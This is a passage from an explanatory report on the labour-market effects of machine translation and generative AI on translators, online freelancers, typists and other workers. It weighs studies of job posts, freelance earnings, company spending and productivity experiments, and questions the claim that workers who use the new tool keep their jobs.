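Hourly pay shifts that cost to the client, and most freelancers in both countries would prefer it for post-editing, but Belgian agencies seldom agree to it. In Switzerland, more freelancers sell post-editing directly to clients, and those who charge by the hour get an average of about €99, slightly more than they get for revising a human translation. That average comes from only 25 people, but it shows that post-editing can pay well when the translator has a direct client and charges for time. In Belgium, only 21% of those who post-edit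 for agencies are satisfied with their pay for it, according to the same researchers' *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (2025).

### Google Translate and the jobs that never appeared

In *Lost in translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) studied how Google Translate affected translators' jobs in the United States after it became a phone app in 2010. They divided the country into 695 local labour markets and measured the use of Google Translate in each by how often people there searched for it on Google. They then compared the growth of translator and interpreter jobs in markets with more and fewer searches.

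Translation jobs grew more slowly where people searched for machine translation more. According to notes on the research at Coconote, job growth was 0.7 percentage points lower for each 1% increase in use. By Frey's own account, this adds up to about 28,000 fewer new jobs between 2010 and 2023 than there would have been without machine translation. The whole occupation had about 69,400 jobs in 2021. The estimate covers jobs that employers never created, so it doesn't show how many working translators were dismissed.

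Simply comparing places could mislead in either direction. A city with a growing immigrant population may search for Google Translate more and also hire more interpreters, which would hide some of the harm. A town may turn to Google because it has trouble finding translators, which would exaggerate the harm. To correct for such biases, Llanos-Paredes and Frey also used an instrumental variable, as economists did when they used China's sales to other rich countries to study American job losses. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one. The link between Google Translate and slower job growth held up.

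A harder problem is that searches don't measure what businesses buy. A student with Spanish homework may search for Google Translate, while an agency with machine translation built into its software doesn't need to. If searches are a rough measure of business use, the true effect is probably larger than the estimate. If they mostly reflect something else, such as tourism, the estimate could be too high or too low.

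Translation can also be done remotely, so a company in Ohio can stop paying a translator in Oregon. A comparison of local markets would miss that loss or put it in the wrong place. The study makes a good case that machine translation slowed hiring, but its figure of 28,000 is rough.

The researchers also looked at millions of job advertisements. Where people used machine translation more, fewer employers asked for Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese. Some of the displaced work therefore probably belonged to bilingual office staff who were not called translators.

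### What buyers did after 2016 and 2022

Records of actual purchases avoid the problem with searches. In late 2016 Google began replacing its old system, which pieced together phrases, with a neural network that translated whole sentences and produced translations that read much more naturally. Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal studied the effect on a large online marketplace for freelance work. An early version of the research, *Does AI Replace Labor (yet) ?*, reports a considerable drop in purchases of human translation for the languages the new system covered. A later version, *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, reports fewer sales both across the market and for individual translators.

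The published version, *AI-Driven Human Task Substitution*, distinguishes ordinary translation from transcreation, in which a translator rewrites text such as an advertising slogan to suit another culture. It uses difference-in-differences to study purchases in 2016–17 and 2022–23. Google's neural system reduced demand for ordinary translation but had no detectable effect on transcreation. ChatGPT reduced demand for both, and by considerably more.

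A translator who looked at the evidence in 2017 could reasonably have decided to move into creative work, and the move would have helped for about six years.

The Financial Times reports that new translation projects on the major marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release. The loss for the profession as a whole is probably smaller, because many marketplace clients want small, cheap jobs and can easily try a free tool first.

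### How much worse the machine was

Machine translation was clearly worse than professional work for most of this period, though the gap varied widely. Antonio Toral and Andy Way (2018) trained a neural system to translate novels from English into Catalan. Readers rated 17% to 34% of its sentences, depending on the book, as equal to a professional's. Breena Taira and colleagues (2021) tested Google Translate on instructions that emergency departments give to patients going home. It preserved the meaning 94% of the time in Spanish, but only 55% in Armenian.

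Judgments of translation quality also depend on how much text people see. Samuel Läubli and colleagues (2018) had professional translators compare human and machine translations of Chinese news. The translators showed no clear preference on accuracy when they saw single sentences, but preferred the human version when they read whole articles. A machine that translates each sentence separately can, for instance, use two different names for the same thing, which readers notice only when they see the sentences together.

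All these tests are older than today's models, which can take in a whole document at once. *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (2026), from Britain's Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL), says AI improved much faster than expected in the previous year, including in Arabic and Chinese. The institute, which represents translators, now thinks the profession's old message that AI does badly in non-European languages is probably wrong for a growing number of them. Olga Beregovaya of Smartling, which sells translation software, says in Chain of Thought's *Does AI replace human translators?* (2026) that in languages with little training data, the output still reads fluently but gets facts and cultural references wrong.

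The quality gap between machine and human translation has shrunk, but Colliander (2026) reports in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* that fluency makes the remaining errors harder to find. Readers used to be able to tell from clumsy wording that a translation might be unreliable. A company that can't read the Japanese version of its manual was never likely to spot a mistake, and now its Japanese customers may not suspect one either.

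Some buyers accept bad output. In a survey by ELIS Research, translators and agencies said clients were using AI to cut costs even where the results were "sub-standard". They compete with AI, so they have a reason to say this, and ELIS Research warns that its data are opinions. But their claim fits what the analyst Arle Lommel told Lee, who wrote about the profession in 2023. Lommel said many uses don't need perfect accuracy, and the alternative to a cheap translation is usually no translation.

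### Law, medicine and literature

Clients still pay for human translation where mistakes are expensive. Barbara Leon, who translates legal documents between English and Spanish, told Lee that ChatGPT would translate "trust" with the Spanish word for confidence. There are 20 or 30 ways to translate the legal term, and choosing one takes knowledge of both countries' law. Current models handle such terms much better, but Leon is also protected because some courts and government agencies accept a document only if a qualified translator has signed it. Similar rules benefited American radiologists.

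Medical work has protected some translators too. Huxiu's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026) describes a Chinese translator called Anna, whose company lost half its income in the pandemic and then concentrated on medical work. The company now earns 600,000 to 700,000 yuan a year, not far below its earlier level, but much of that comes from conference interpreting, where top rates have risen. Huxiu reports that rates for written translation across the Chinese market have fallen to about 150 to 200 yuan per thousand characters, and often less, from 350 to 500 yuan for high-end work.

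Literary translators have kept much of their work, but that work was never very secure. Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing, told Fan that no proper publisher would print a machine's draft unedited. A publisher could still have a person edit the draft, and in late 2024 the Dutch publisher Veen Bosch & Keuning announced a trial of this with AI translations of a few commercial novels. In a survey earlier that year of members of the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36% of the translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. In a Finnish survey that Girletti and Lefer cite, literary translators earned less than business and audiovisual translators.

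Not every translator can benefit from the common advice to specialise. Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) found in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* that more translators in Quebec described themselves as generalists than chose any particular specialism. If most of these generalists moved into law and medicine, they would compete with the translators already working in those fields.

### More translation, then fewer translators

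Cheaper translation led people to translate far more. Google Translate alone now handles about a trillion words a month, according to Colliander. Translating that much by hand would take about 19 million full-time translators, each doing 2,500 words a day, so hardly any of it would have been paid human work. But the paid market grew as well. Lommel estimated that post-edited translation cost clients about 60% as much as ordinary translation, and many used the savings to have more text translated. Lee cites an estimate that worldwide revenue from language services rose 23% after inflation between 2012 and 2022.

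For a while this was enough to create jobs. Michigan Public (2024) reports that the number of American translators and interpreters grew by 49% between 2008 and 2018. Lee reports growth of only 19% between 2010 and 2021, but that period leaves out the first two years of growth and includes the pandemic, which hit interpreters hard. The median income of translators and interpreters fell 8% over Lee's period, from $60,357 to $55,483 in 2023 dollars.

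As one of Lee's readers pointed out, median pay can fall without any translator taking a pay cut if the trade adds many new, badly paid jobs.

Since then the number of jobs has fallen too. The Financial Times finds that translators' and interpreters' share of American employment is almost 20% below its peak, and that their typical pay has settled below the average for all workers for the first time. These figures exclude freelancers, who have probably done worse because clients can drop them without notice. Canada's Translation Bureau, the country's largest employer of translators, plans to cut a quarter of its staff by 2030.

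China is a partial exception. Its translation workforce is still growing, by 0.9% a year, although the industry's output fell in 2025. Peng notes that the output figure leaves out technology companies that sell AI translation, so the total amount of translation may well have grown.

European freelancers reported an overall fall in prices for the first time in the 2024 edition of the European Language Industry Survey. A year later, almost one in four was considering giving up freelance work. Among those with less than two years' experience, the share who saw translation as a viable long-term career dropped from 69% to 41%. But in another European survey in 2024, about 70% of 600 respondents said their rates had held steady or risen, though steady rates lose value to inflation. None of these surveys used a random sample, and none could count people who had already left the profession.

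### What learning the tool was worth

Translators who adopted machine translation gained little advantage over the others, because almost everyone adopted it. Agencies could keep most of the savings from faster work or pass them on to clients, and a translator who objected to the rate was easy to replace. So post-editing, the work of correcting machine drafts, preserved the hourly income of translators who worked fast on good drafts or could charge by the hour. Many others earned less or worked harder for the same money.

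Experience sometimes made translators less willing to take post-editing work. In a French survey from 2022, 57% of translators refused it because it was dull or badly paid. Several experienced translators told the Financial Times that they also refused it, and that less skilled people were taking their place. The people most able to catch a machine's mistakes were often the ones who left, contrary to the tool-user claim that the best users of a tool will push out the rest.

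Not all translators who stayed are unhappy. Sakamoto, Van Laar and colleagues surveyed 381 members of a British translators' institute in 2024 (*Translators’ Work-Related Quality of Life*, 2025). Those who did more post-editing found their pay less fair and were less satisfied with their work overall, but they enjoyed post-editing itself more, perhaps because people who hate it avoid it. How much post-editing they did was unrelated to whether they planned to stay in the profession. Two thirds of all respondents expected to stay at least five more years. Their average age was 54, so some of the others may have been about to retire.

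Newcomers, by contrast, can get post-editing work, but it seldom leads to better jobs. Huxiu describes Chinese clients who want translators with years of experience, while the simple jobs that once provided that experience now go to machines or pay as little as 30 or 40 yuan per thousand characters. In Quebec, nearly half of the translators who could supervise trainees had become less willing to do so, or had stopped, because of AI.

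Anna, the medical specialist, regards AI as a way to work more efficiently, and she is the kind of worker the tool-user claim describes. Her competitors have the same software, but they lack her knowledge of medicine and her list of clients.

Post-editing may itself be temporary. In China, companies deliver nearly 30% of translation tasks with no human involvement and use post-editing for about another 40%. The Financial Times reports that more firms elsewhere are dropping the human check because they are satisfied with the machine's output. Those firms now pay almost nothing for a translated page.

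## Online freelancers since ChatGPT

Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* suggests looking for the first effects of AI in online labour marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr. One reason it gives is that a client can replace a freelancer with AI just by no longer ordering blog posts, whereas a company that replaces an employee has to dismiss somebody and then find someone else to do the parts of the job that the AI can't.

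Estimates of the number of online gig workers in 2023 range from 154 million to 435 million (Stephany, 2026, *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*). Translators on freelancing sites had lost work to Google's translation software before 2022. Most other freelancers first faced competition from AI that year, when the first popular image generators appeared, followed by ChatGPT on 30 November.

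### Fewer jobs for writers and designers

In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) collected about 1.4 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed marketplace. They compared writing, software and engineering jobs, which a chatbot could plausibly do, with data entry, video and audio jobs, which they expected it to affect less. Posts fell in both groups after ChatGPT's release, so they used difference-in-differences to measure how much more posts fell in the first group.

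Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for the exposed jobs had fallen 21% relative to posts for the comparison jobs. The relative fall was largest for writing, at 30%, followed by software and web development at 21% and engineering at 10%. After image generators appeared, posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell 17% relative to the comparison jobs. The comparison jobs included data entry, which is an odd example of work that AI can't do. If ChatGPT reduced demand for data entry too, the true losses were larger than these figures.

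As few as a quarter of the job posts on this site led to a hire, so Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, looked at the work that freelancers actually got. They used the job histories of about 80,000 people on Upwork, up to April 2023, to compare writers, editors and proofreaders with freelancers in less exposed occupations. The writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2%, relative to the others. Designers and illustrators had nearly identical losses after the image generators came out.

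These losses were small in dollar terms. The average freelancer in the sample earned about $180 a month on Upwork, so 5.2% is about $9. The percentages are also rough. Most freelancers earned nothing in a typical month, and a percentage change from zero is undefined, so the economists had to transform the figures. Without the control variables, the fall in earnings shrinks to 3.5% and is no longer statistically significant, although the fall in jobs still is. However, the data leave out people who had closed their accounts before April 2023, and they may have lost the most.

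Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted more than 3 million posts into 116 kinds of work. They called a kind of work substitutable if a non-expert with a chatbot could do it about as well as an expert. They called it complementary if a chatbot could halve an expert's time but a non-expert still couldn't do it well. They assigned these labels with help from an OpenAI model and checked them by hand.

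Posts for substitutable work fell by 24% relative to posts for work that chatbots barely affected. Nearly all the loss was in jobs lasting three weeks or less. On the study's estimates, posts for substitutable work fell by about 11% outright, which accounts for less than half of the gap. The rest came from 17% growth in posts for the barely affected work. The article's figure for the outright fall is 7%, but it comes from adding percentages that should be multiplied.

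The losses also varied within writing. Job posts for "About us" pages fell by 59%, and those for blog writing by 20%. AI also created new tasks on the same site. Demand for people who could build AI chatbots nearly tripled, and demand for machine-learning programmers rose by about a quarter. But few people who had been writing "About us" pages could have built a chatbot instead.

Pamela Mishkin, who co-wrote the study in a personal capacity, worked at OpenAI. Most of the other researchers on these three studies work at universities and research institutes and have no obvious stake in the results.

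Research on 312,143 freelancers, co-written by an Upwork employee and described by Knowledge at Wharton, looks more reassuring. It found that total earnings and contracts on the platform held steady after ChatGPT's release. This is consistent with the other studies, because growth in programming can offset losses in writing. The mix of freelancers also changed, as those who had joined before ChatGPT submitted 51 to 62% fewer bids while newcomers kept arriving.

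Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, found that demand for freelancers fell more than supply in the fields exposed to AI, so each remaining job attracted more bids.

### Top-rated freelancers

Upwork gives a "Top Rated" badge to freelancers with strong records, and about a third of the people in the study of Upwork earnings had one. Hui and colleagues found that writers without a badge lost about 1.7% of their monthly jobs, while those with one lost more than twice that share. Badge holders should have lost less than the rest if clients had used AI only for low-paid, undemanding jobs.

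The badge was one of six measures of quality, along with past jobs, past earnings, the skill level of past jobs, hourly rate and success rate. Applying all six to writers and to designers gives twelve comparisons. The better freelancers lost significantly more jobs in eight of them and significantly fewer in none. The badge made no clear difference among designers.

A good record therefore most likely didn't protect freelancers in these fields, but it is much less certain that the best freelancers suffered most. Someone who wins one job a year has almost no work to lose in five months, so successful freelancers could look worse off simply because they had more jobs to lose. The researchers also had data on badges, hourly rates and success rates only from April 2023, so they don't know who had a badge when ChatGPT appeared.

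In the study, writers who had earned twice as much as others lost roughly an additional 0.35% of jobs and 1.2% of income. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, a press release about the study, makes the effect sound much larger. It quotes Hui as saying that for every 1% increase in past earnings, a freelancer lost an additional 0.5% of jobs and 1.7% of income. At that rate, a writer who had earned 60% more than a colleague would have lost all their income. The study uses the same wording, but its estimates are for a one-unit increase in the logarithm of past earnings, which means earnings about 2.7 times as high.

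Hui and colleagues suggest that AI may have narrowed the quality gap between freelancers by helping weaker ones more than strong ones. The strong ones also charged more and didn't cut their prices much after ChatGPT arrived, so clients may have had more reason to switch to a cheaper freelancer or use ChatGPT instead.

Experience did help in some fields. Teutloff and colleagues compared job posts by the experience level clients asked for. In substitutable work, posts for experienced freelancers fell at least as much as posts for beginners, while in complementary work only posts for beginners fell clearly, by about 15%. A senior programmer whom AI makes faster was in a better position than a senior copywriter whose client could use AI directly. *AI and jobs*, a later review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), calls the evidence on beginners from freelancing sites "mild".

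The results for complementary work give the tool-user claim some support. So does Liu and colleagues' further finding that freelancers who built AI into their work attracted more jobs. But keen, well-organised freelancers may have adopted AI sooner, and might have won more jobs without it.

### What companies saved

Studies of job posts can't show whether the missing clients were paying for AI instead. The American company Ramp sells software that businesses use to pay bills and manage company cards, so it can see what its customers spend on freelancers and on AI. Stevens (2026) used these records in *Payrolls to Prompts* to follow companies that had bought work on freelance marketplaces in the first half of 2022. Stevens is Ramp's director of applied science, and Ramp uses the findings to promote its data on business spending.

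Online freelance marketplaces' share of company spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the businesses that paid for freelancers in spring 2022 were not paying for any three years later.

To connect the two trends, Stevens grouped companies by how heavily they had relied on freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT, and compared each group with the least reliant one. The cost of replacing a dollar of freelance work is then

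rise in AI's share of spending / fall in the marketplaces' share of spending.

Stevens estimates that companies in the most exposed group spent $0.03 on AI for every dollar they stopped paying freelancers. They saved the other 97 cents, and each dollar of AI replaced about $33 of freelance work. Companies in the middle group spent $0.30 and saved 70 cents, so each dollar of AI replaced about $3.30 of freelance work. Stevens thinks the true figure is between the two. The middle group's figure is less certain because its result was statistically significant only in the last quarter.

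Stevens describes the saving in the most exposed group as "20 to 25x", which fits a cost of $0.04 or $0.05 rather than $0.03. The changes in spending that Stevens reports for this group, a rise of 0.8 percentage points for AI and a fall of 15 for the marketplaces, also fit the higher cost.

The most exposed companies had begun to spend less on freelancers before ChatGPT existed. Some were probably finishing large projects, and a company that Stevens selected for its heavy freelance spending in one quarter would tend to spend less later anyway. Stevens's method counts this fall in spending as a saving from AI.

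Ramp's data also don't show how much time a company's own staff spend writing prompts and checking results, or how many engineers it hires to run its AI systems. The figures leave out AI from Google, Meta and Microsoft.

The table shows how much the first two problems could matter, assuming for illustration that half of the fall in freelance spending would have happened anyway and that staff time costs 40 cents for each dollar of freelance work replaced.

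| Saving per dollar of freelance work replaced | Most exposed companies | Middle group |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only the AI spending | $0.97 | $0.70 |
| Adding staff time | $0.57 | $0.30 |
| If half of the fall would have happened anyway | $0.94 | $0.40 |
| With both adjustments | $0.54 | nothing |

The most exposed companies still save a good deal under these assumptions, but for the middle group AI becomes so-so automation at best. Stevens doesn't measure quality either. Ramp's records would look the same whether a company replaced a good copywriter with mediocre AI text or with equally good text. The study therefore supports the cheaper-producer claim on price but can't show whether companies accept worse work.

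Ramp's May 2026 update, *What the jobs report won't show* (Moretti, 2026), reports that 58.5% of the businesses that used freelancers in 2022 had stopped entirely by the first quarter of 2026, up about eight percentage points from spring 2025. Ramp doesn't say how many businesses stopped using freelancers over a similar period before ChatGPT, so some of this may be ordinary turnover.

By then the marketplaces' share of spending had fallen to 0.10% and AI's share had risen to 5.98%. These companies had never spent more than a small fraction of that 5.98% on marketplace freelancers, so most of their AI spending must have gone to something other than replacing them. It is hard to tell from the totals alone how many freelancers AI replaced.

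### The adoption bind

Most freelancers seem to use AI themselves. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), Hasan interviewed 30 online freelancers in Bangladesh between May and August 2025. Hasan used to freelance online and now works at Syracuse University. Research grants paid for the study, and Hasan has no apparent commercial interest in it.

Of the 30 freelancers, 21 used generative AI in their work and 16 said it was replacing freelance work. Thirteen reported both. Most of those who expected replacement thought it would affect others, such as beginners, people doing basic tasks or people in another field. Mehedi Hasan Limon, who works in marketing and design, repeated the tool-user claim almost word for word, saying AI would replace "those who cannot do anything", while fairly good freelancers could use it to produce more.

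Hasan calls the freelancers' situation the "adoption bind." Each freelancer adopts AI to stay ahead, but competitors and clients have the same tools, so the work looks easier, the price drops, and the client gets the benefit of the time saved.

Sajjad Hossain, a student, said the freelancers he knew had an informal rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but people were now doing it for one, two or three. At those prices, a designer has to sell 1.7 to 5 times as many logos to earn the same. Like the stocking knitters, Hossain first blamed inexperienced newcomers for underbidding, and only then blamed AI and template sites such as Canva.

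Clients can also use AI as a bargaining tool. When Israt Jahan, a freelance marketer, asks why a client is offering less than she quoted, the client says, "I can do this with AI, too." The client may be wrong, but Jahan can't easily prove it, and with so many other freelancers bidding, she may have to accept the lower price.

The interviews are better evidence of how prices can fall than of how often they do. Only three of the 30 people interviewed described pressure on prices directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered what they charged. Hasan found the interviewees through personal contacts and Facebook groups, and 25 of them were students. For a similar study in Nairobi, *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, Latif (2026) surveyed 52 freelancers and interviewed 20. They also reported tougher competition, although adapting their skills and using AI affected how much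 they worried about losing work.

If the bind is common, it weakens the tool-user claim without refuting it, since freelancers who refuse to use AI may do even worse. Learning to use AI would then help freelancers keep getting work but wouldn't protect their income, much as post-editing kept many translators in work at lower rates.

The larger studies disagree about prices. Teutloff and colleagues estimated that clients' budgets for substitutable work fell by about 12%, though the change narrowly missed statistical significance. The published version of *Who Is AI Replacing?* finds that the remaining exposed jobs were more complex and paid more. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* puts the rise in budgets at 5.7%.

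The average budget of posted jobs can rise even if no job pays more. Suppose clients post five simple jobs at $50 and five hard ones at $150, for an average of $100. If they then use AI for two of the simple jobs, the average of the remaining eight is $112.50, even though no price has changed and freelancers have lost $100 of work.

### Larger projects that use AI

The most optimistic account, *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), was written entirely by employees of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Upwork, which makes money when clients hire freelancers. Both companies have a lot to gain from such an account. The paper compares ordinary posts on Upwork with AI-related ones, which ask for AI skills or tools, or for someone to improve AI output.

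Fixed budgets for AI-related projects were about 52% higher than for other projects in the same field and month. Clients offered only 1.5% more per hour, but freelancers on AI-related hourly contracts worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Multiplying the two gives about 43% more money per contract, nearly all of it for extra hours. The larger fixed budgets probably pay for larger projects too. Freelancers who win these projects still benefit, which fits the tool-user claim better than most of the evidence from these sites, but it doesn't mean that AI skills earn them a noticeably better rate.

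The comparison is also between posts rather than people, so it can't show whether this work went to copywriters who learned to use AI or to programmers. Chin and colleagues say the results are descriptive and don't show what AI caused.

Video and animation made up nearly 10% of Upwork's posts in the first half of 2026, 1.4 percentage points more than a year earlier. Between early 2023 and late 2025, their share of all posts grew by about a third. But the total number of posts was falling over that period. The report shows this indirectly, by noting that content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as posts overall, but it doesn't give the size of the overall fall. If the total fell by a quarter, a one-third rise in share would leave the number of video and animation posts unchanged.

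Part of the report supports the cheaper-producer claim, which is notable given who wrote it. Chin and colleagues compared how much people used ChatGPT for 63 fields of work with how often clients had hired freelancers in those fields in early 2023. In 43 of them, the pattern was as expected if people were using ChatGPT instead of hiring. Fields with heavy ChatGPT use relative to earlier hiring lost share on Upwork, and those with light use gained it. Content writing lost nearly a third of its share of posts in one year. The other 20 fields went the opposite way, so ChatGPT use alone doesn't explain which freelancers lose work.

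### Who does the work now

Many clients now write their own copy with a chatbot. Content writing made up about 14% of the ChatGPT conversations in Chin and colleagues' sample but little more than 1% of recent Upwork posts. Some of those conversations produced text that nobody would have paid for, but others must have replaced freelance orders. As with dial telephones, customers now do part of the work themselves, in this case writing the prompt and reading the result.

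Other clients still hire a person, but later in the process and for less of the work. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) draws on interviews with freelancers whose clients make a first version with AI, notice that it sounds like a machine, and then pay someone less to fix it than they used to pay for original work. This position paper gives no figures for how common the practice is. It cites an experiment in which people paid less for work made with AI even when its quality was the same, so freelancers may have to accept lower pay just for using AI.

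In software, the work left after a client has used AI can be harder than the original job. Faisal Chowdhury, a web developer, told Hasan that clients often build 60 to 70% of a project with AI and then get stuck, and that it takes a fairly senior developer to finish it. This favours experienced programmers but leaves beginners with fewer simple jobs to learn on.

None of these studies compared the AI's work with what the freelancers used to deliver, so they can't show whether the replacement was worse. Teutloff and colleagues assume similar quality when they label work substitutable, while the clients in Rajpal's account noticed faults. A shop owner who writes product descriptions with ChatGPT can read them before publishing, but can't easily find out how many more customers a better writer would have brought in.

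## Whether workers who use the new tool keep their jobs

The claim that workers who use the new tool keep their jobs is more likely to be true of employees than of freelancers. A freelancer in the adoption bind passes much of the benefit of AI to clients. Employers can't replace staff as easily as clients can switch freelancers, and an employee who learns a new tool before everyone else may get a raise or keep their job in the next round of layoffs. When computers reached offices in the 1980s, the people who used them earned more than those who didn't.

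### Computers and pencils

Krueger (1991), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, compared the hourly pay of Americans who used a computer at work with the pay of those who didn't. In 1989 the computer users earned 38% more, but they also had more education. The gap fell to about 21% after adjusting for schooling, experience and similar differences, then to 14% when comparing people in similar occupations, and to 11% after also adjusting for industry.

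To test whether computer users earned more only because they were abler, Krueger looked at people who used a computer only at home. They earned 7% more than people who used no computer, while people who used one only at work earned nearly 18% more, so using it on the job did seem to matter.

Secretaries are a better test, because they all did similar work. The share who used a computer rose from 46% in 1984 to 77% in 1989, and in 1989 those who used one earned about 9% more than those who didn't. Krueger also surveyed temporary employment agencies in four cities. On average, the agencies estimated typical pay at $12.77 an hour for a secretary with computer skills and $9.14 for an otherwise identical secretary without them, a difference of 40%.

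The agencies' answers also suggest that the advantage might not last. Of those surveyed, 62% trained secretaries before sending them to a client, nearly always at the agency's own expense, even though the secretaries were free to leave afterwards. Krueger took this as a sign that computer skills were valuable. It also suggests that the skills were quick to teach, since an agency would be unlikely to pay for a long course if the secretary could then leave. Across the white-collar occupations Krueger examined, the premium tended to be smaller where more people used computers.

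In *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, DiNardo and Pischke (1997) repeated the comparison with three large German surveys that also covered other tools. Computer users in Germany had about the same pay advantage as those in the United States. But people who used calculators, telephones or pencils at work also earned a good deal more than people who didn't, and so did people who worked sitting down.

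Almost everybody can use a pencil, so employers had no reason to pay extra for that skill. The pencil premium probably existed because well-paid jobs tend to involve writing things down, and the computer premium could have a similar cause. DiNardo and Pischke showed that a comparison like Krueger's can't separate the value of a skill from the kinds of people and jobs that go with it. They did not show that computer skills were worthless.

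According to Spitz-Oener (2007), research on the question more or less stopped after that. *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* returned to it with a later German survey. By 1998–99 the pencil premium had vanished, while computer users still earned about 15% more. Their jobs had also changed since 1979 and now involved more analysis and more dealing with people. Spitz-Oener suggests that employers were paying for this kind of work, though she calls the explanation speculative. The computer premium did shrink by about 30% when she compared people with similar tasks. But people who worked sitting down still earned more in 1998–99, so the computer premium may still have reflected who used computers rather than the effect of using them.

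If Spitz-Oener is right, learning to use a computer paid off mainly for people whose employers then gave them different work to do.

### Typists who learned word processing

All these studies compare the pay of people who had jobs. A secretary who had lost hers wouldn't appear in them, so even if using a computer did raise pay, the studies don't show that learning to use one protected anyone's job.

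About a million Americans worked as typists in the 1970s. Correcting a paragraph on a typewriter could mean retyping the whole page, so employers had reason to hire fast, accurate typists. Word processors made corrections easy, and typists adopted them so widely that official statistics now list the occupation as "word processors and typists".

The number of full-time typists fell from 282,000 in 2000 to 114,000 in 2010 and 23,000 in 2021, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* (2026). It rose to 48,000 in 2025, but the household survey behind these figures includes so few typists that the rise may be due to chance. The bureau's *Occupations with the largest job declines*, which also covers part-time jobs, lists 40,400 jobs in 2025 and projects 26,500 in 2035.

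The bureau's careers guide, *Data Entry and Information Processing Workers*, attributed the decline to most professionals and managers now doing their own word processing. As with dial telephones, the customer had taken over the work. A manager probably typed more slowly than a trained typist and made more mistakes, but with a word processor the mistakes took almost no effort to fix.

The same guide advised typists to keep upgrading their skills and said prospects would be best for those who knew the right software, which was probably true of the vacancies that remained. It projected that the number of jobs would fall by 12% between 2006 and 2016, but the number of full-time typists fell by about 70%.

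In *The many fallacies of 'AI won't take your job, but someone using AI will'* (2025), Sangeet Paul Choudary calls the slogan "true, but utterly useless" and uses typists to argue against it. Typists did literally lose their work to people using word processors, but those people were their own bosses, who were no better at the work. Choudary argues that typists had earned their living because changing a document was expensive, and that once it became cheap, being the best at it no longer justified a full-time job. Choudary is promoting a book and offers no data on typists, but the employment figures fit the argument well.

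Median pay for the typists who remained rose from $29,430 in 2006 to $49,280 in 2025, or about 5% after inflation, while more than three quarters of the jobs disappeared. Pay alone therefore gave no sign of the decline. Not all the other typists lost their jobs, since typing had often been a first job that led to secretarial or administrative work, and some probably kept typing under another job title.

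### Firms that bought robots

The claim has much stronger support when the tool users are firms. Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016 for *Robots and Firms* (2021). Within four years of adopting robots, a firm produced 20 to 25% more and employed about 10% more people than it otherwise would have. Firms that didn't adopt robots lost jobs. Larger and more productive firms were more likely to buy robots, so the economists gave more weight to non-adopters that had resembled the adopters beforehand.

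In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo found much the same in France. Only 598 of 55,390 manufacturers adopted robots between 2010 and 2015, but these were big firms with about a fifth of all manufacturing jobs. Their employment grew by about 11% relative to other firms. Much of this growth came at the expense of competitors. In an industry as a whole, a rise of 20 percentage points in robot adoption went with a 3.2% fall in jobs.

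Suppose an industry has two firms with 100 workers each. One buys robots, wins customers from the other and grows to 110 workers, while its rival shrinks to 85. The adopter now has 25 more workers than its rival, but the industry has lost five jobs. Looking only at the adopter, or only at the gap between the two firms, would give the impression that robots create jobs.

Manufacturers lose business to competitors that use the new tool. A welder at a shrinking firm may know how to run a robot, but that is little help if the firm doesn't own one. Jobs at firms that adopt robots aren't entirely safe either. In France, production workers made up a smaller share of the adopters' staff after the robots arrived, so the firms' growth favoured other kinds of employee.

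*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (2023), by James Bessen and three colleagues, follows individual Dutch employees whose firms had suddenly spent an unusual amount on automation. These employees became more likely to leave their firms, and over five years they lost about 9% of one year's earnings, mainly because they spent more time out of work.

### Who gains from an AI assistant

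Experiments with AI can measure a tool's effect on workers while avoiding the problem that DiNardo and Pischke raised, because the researchers decide who gets the tool. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks from their own occupations and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and evaluators rated their work 18% higher. The weaker writers gained most, so the gap between weaker and stronger writers shrank.

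Some novices who do better with AI in experiments may not have learned anything. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that these gains may come from "passive pasting", in which people hand in the AI's answer unchanged. An employer who noticed this might question whether the worker was needed.

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support agents at a software company. The company gave the agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. The agents received it at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour on average. The newest and least skilled improved by around 30%, and their answers got better too. The most skilled and experienced became only slightly faster, and the quality of their answers fell a little.

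The AI assistant was trained on past conversations, including those handled by the best agents. Newcomers learned these agents' methods through it and reached a level of skill in two months that had previously taken more than six. AI narrowed the gap between experienced workers and beginners even though both used it, as researchers have suggested it did among freelancers on Upwork.

Neither experiment tested whether the employer still needed all of its workers. If the amount of work is fixed, a 15% productivity gain means 87 people can do the work of 100. Most experiments have used simple, well-defined tasks. On complex work, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find no consistent pattern in whether beginners or experts gain more.

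### Young workers in exposed occupations

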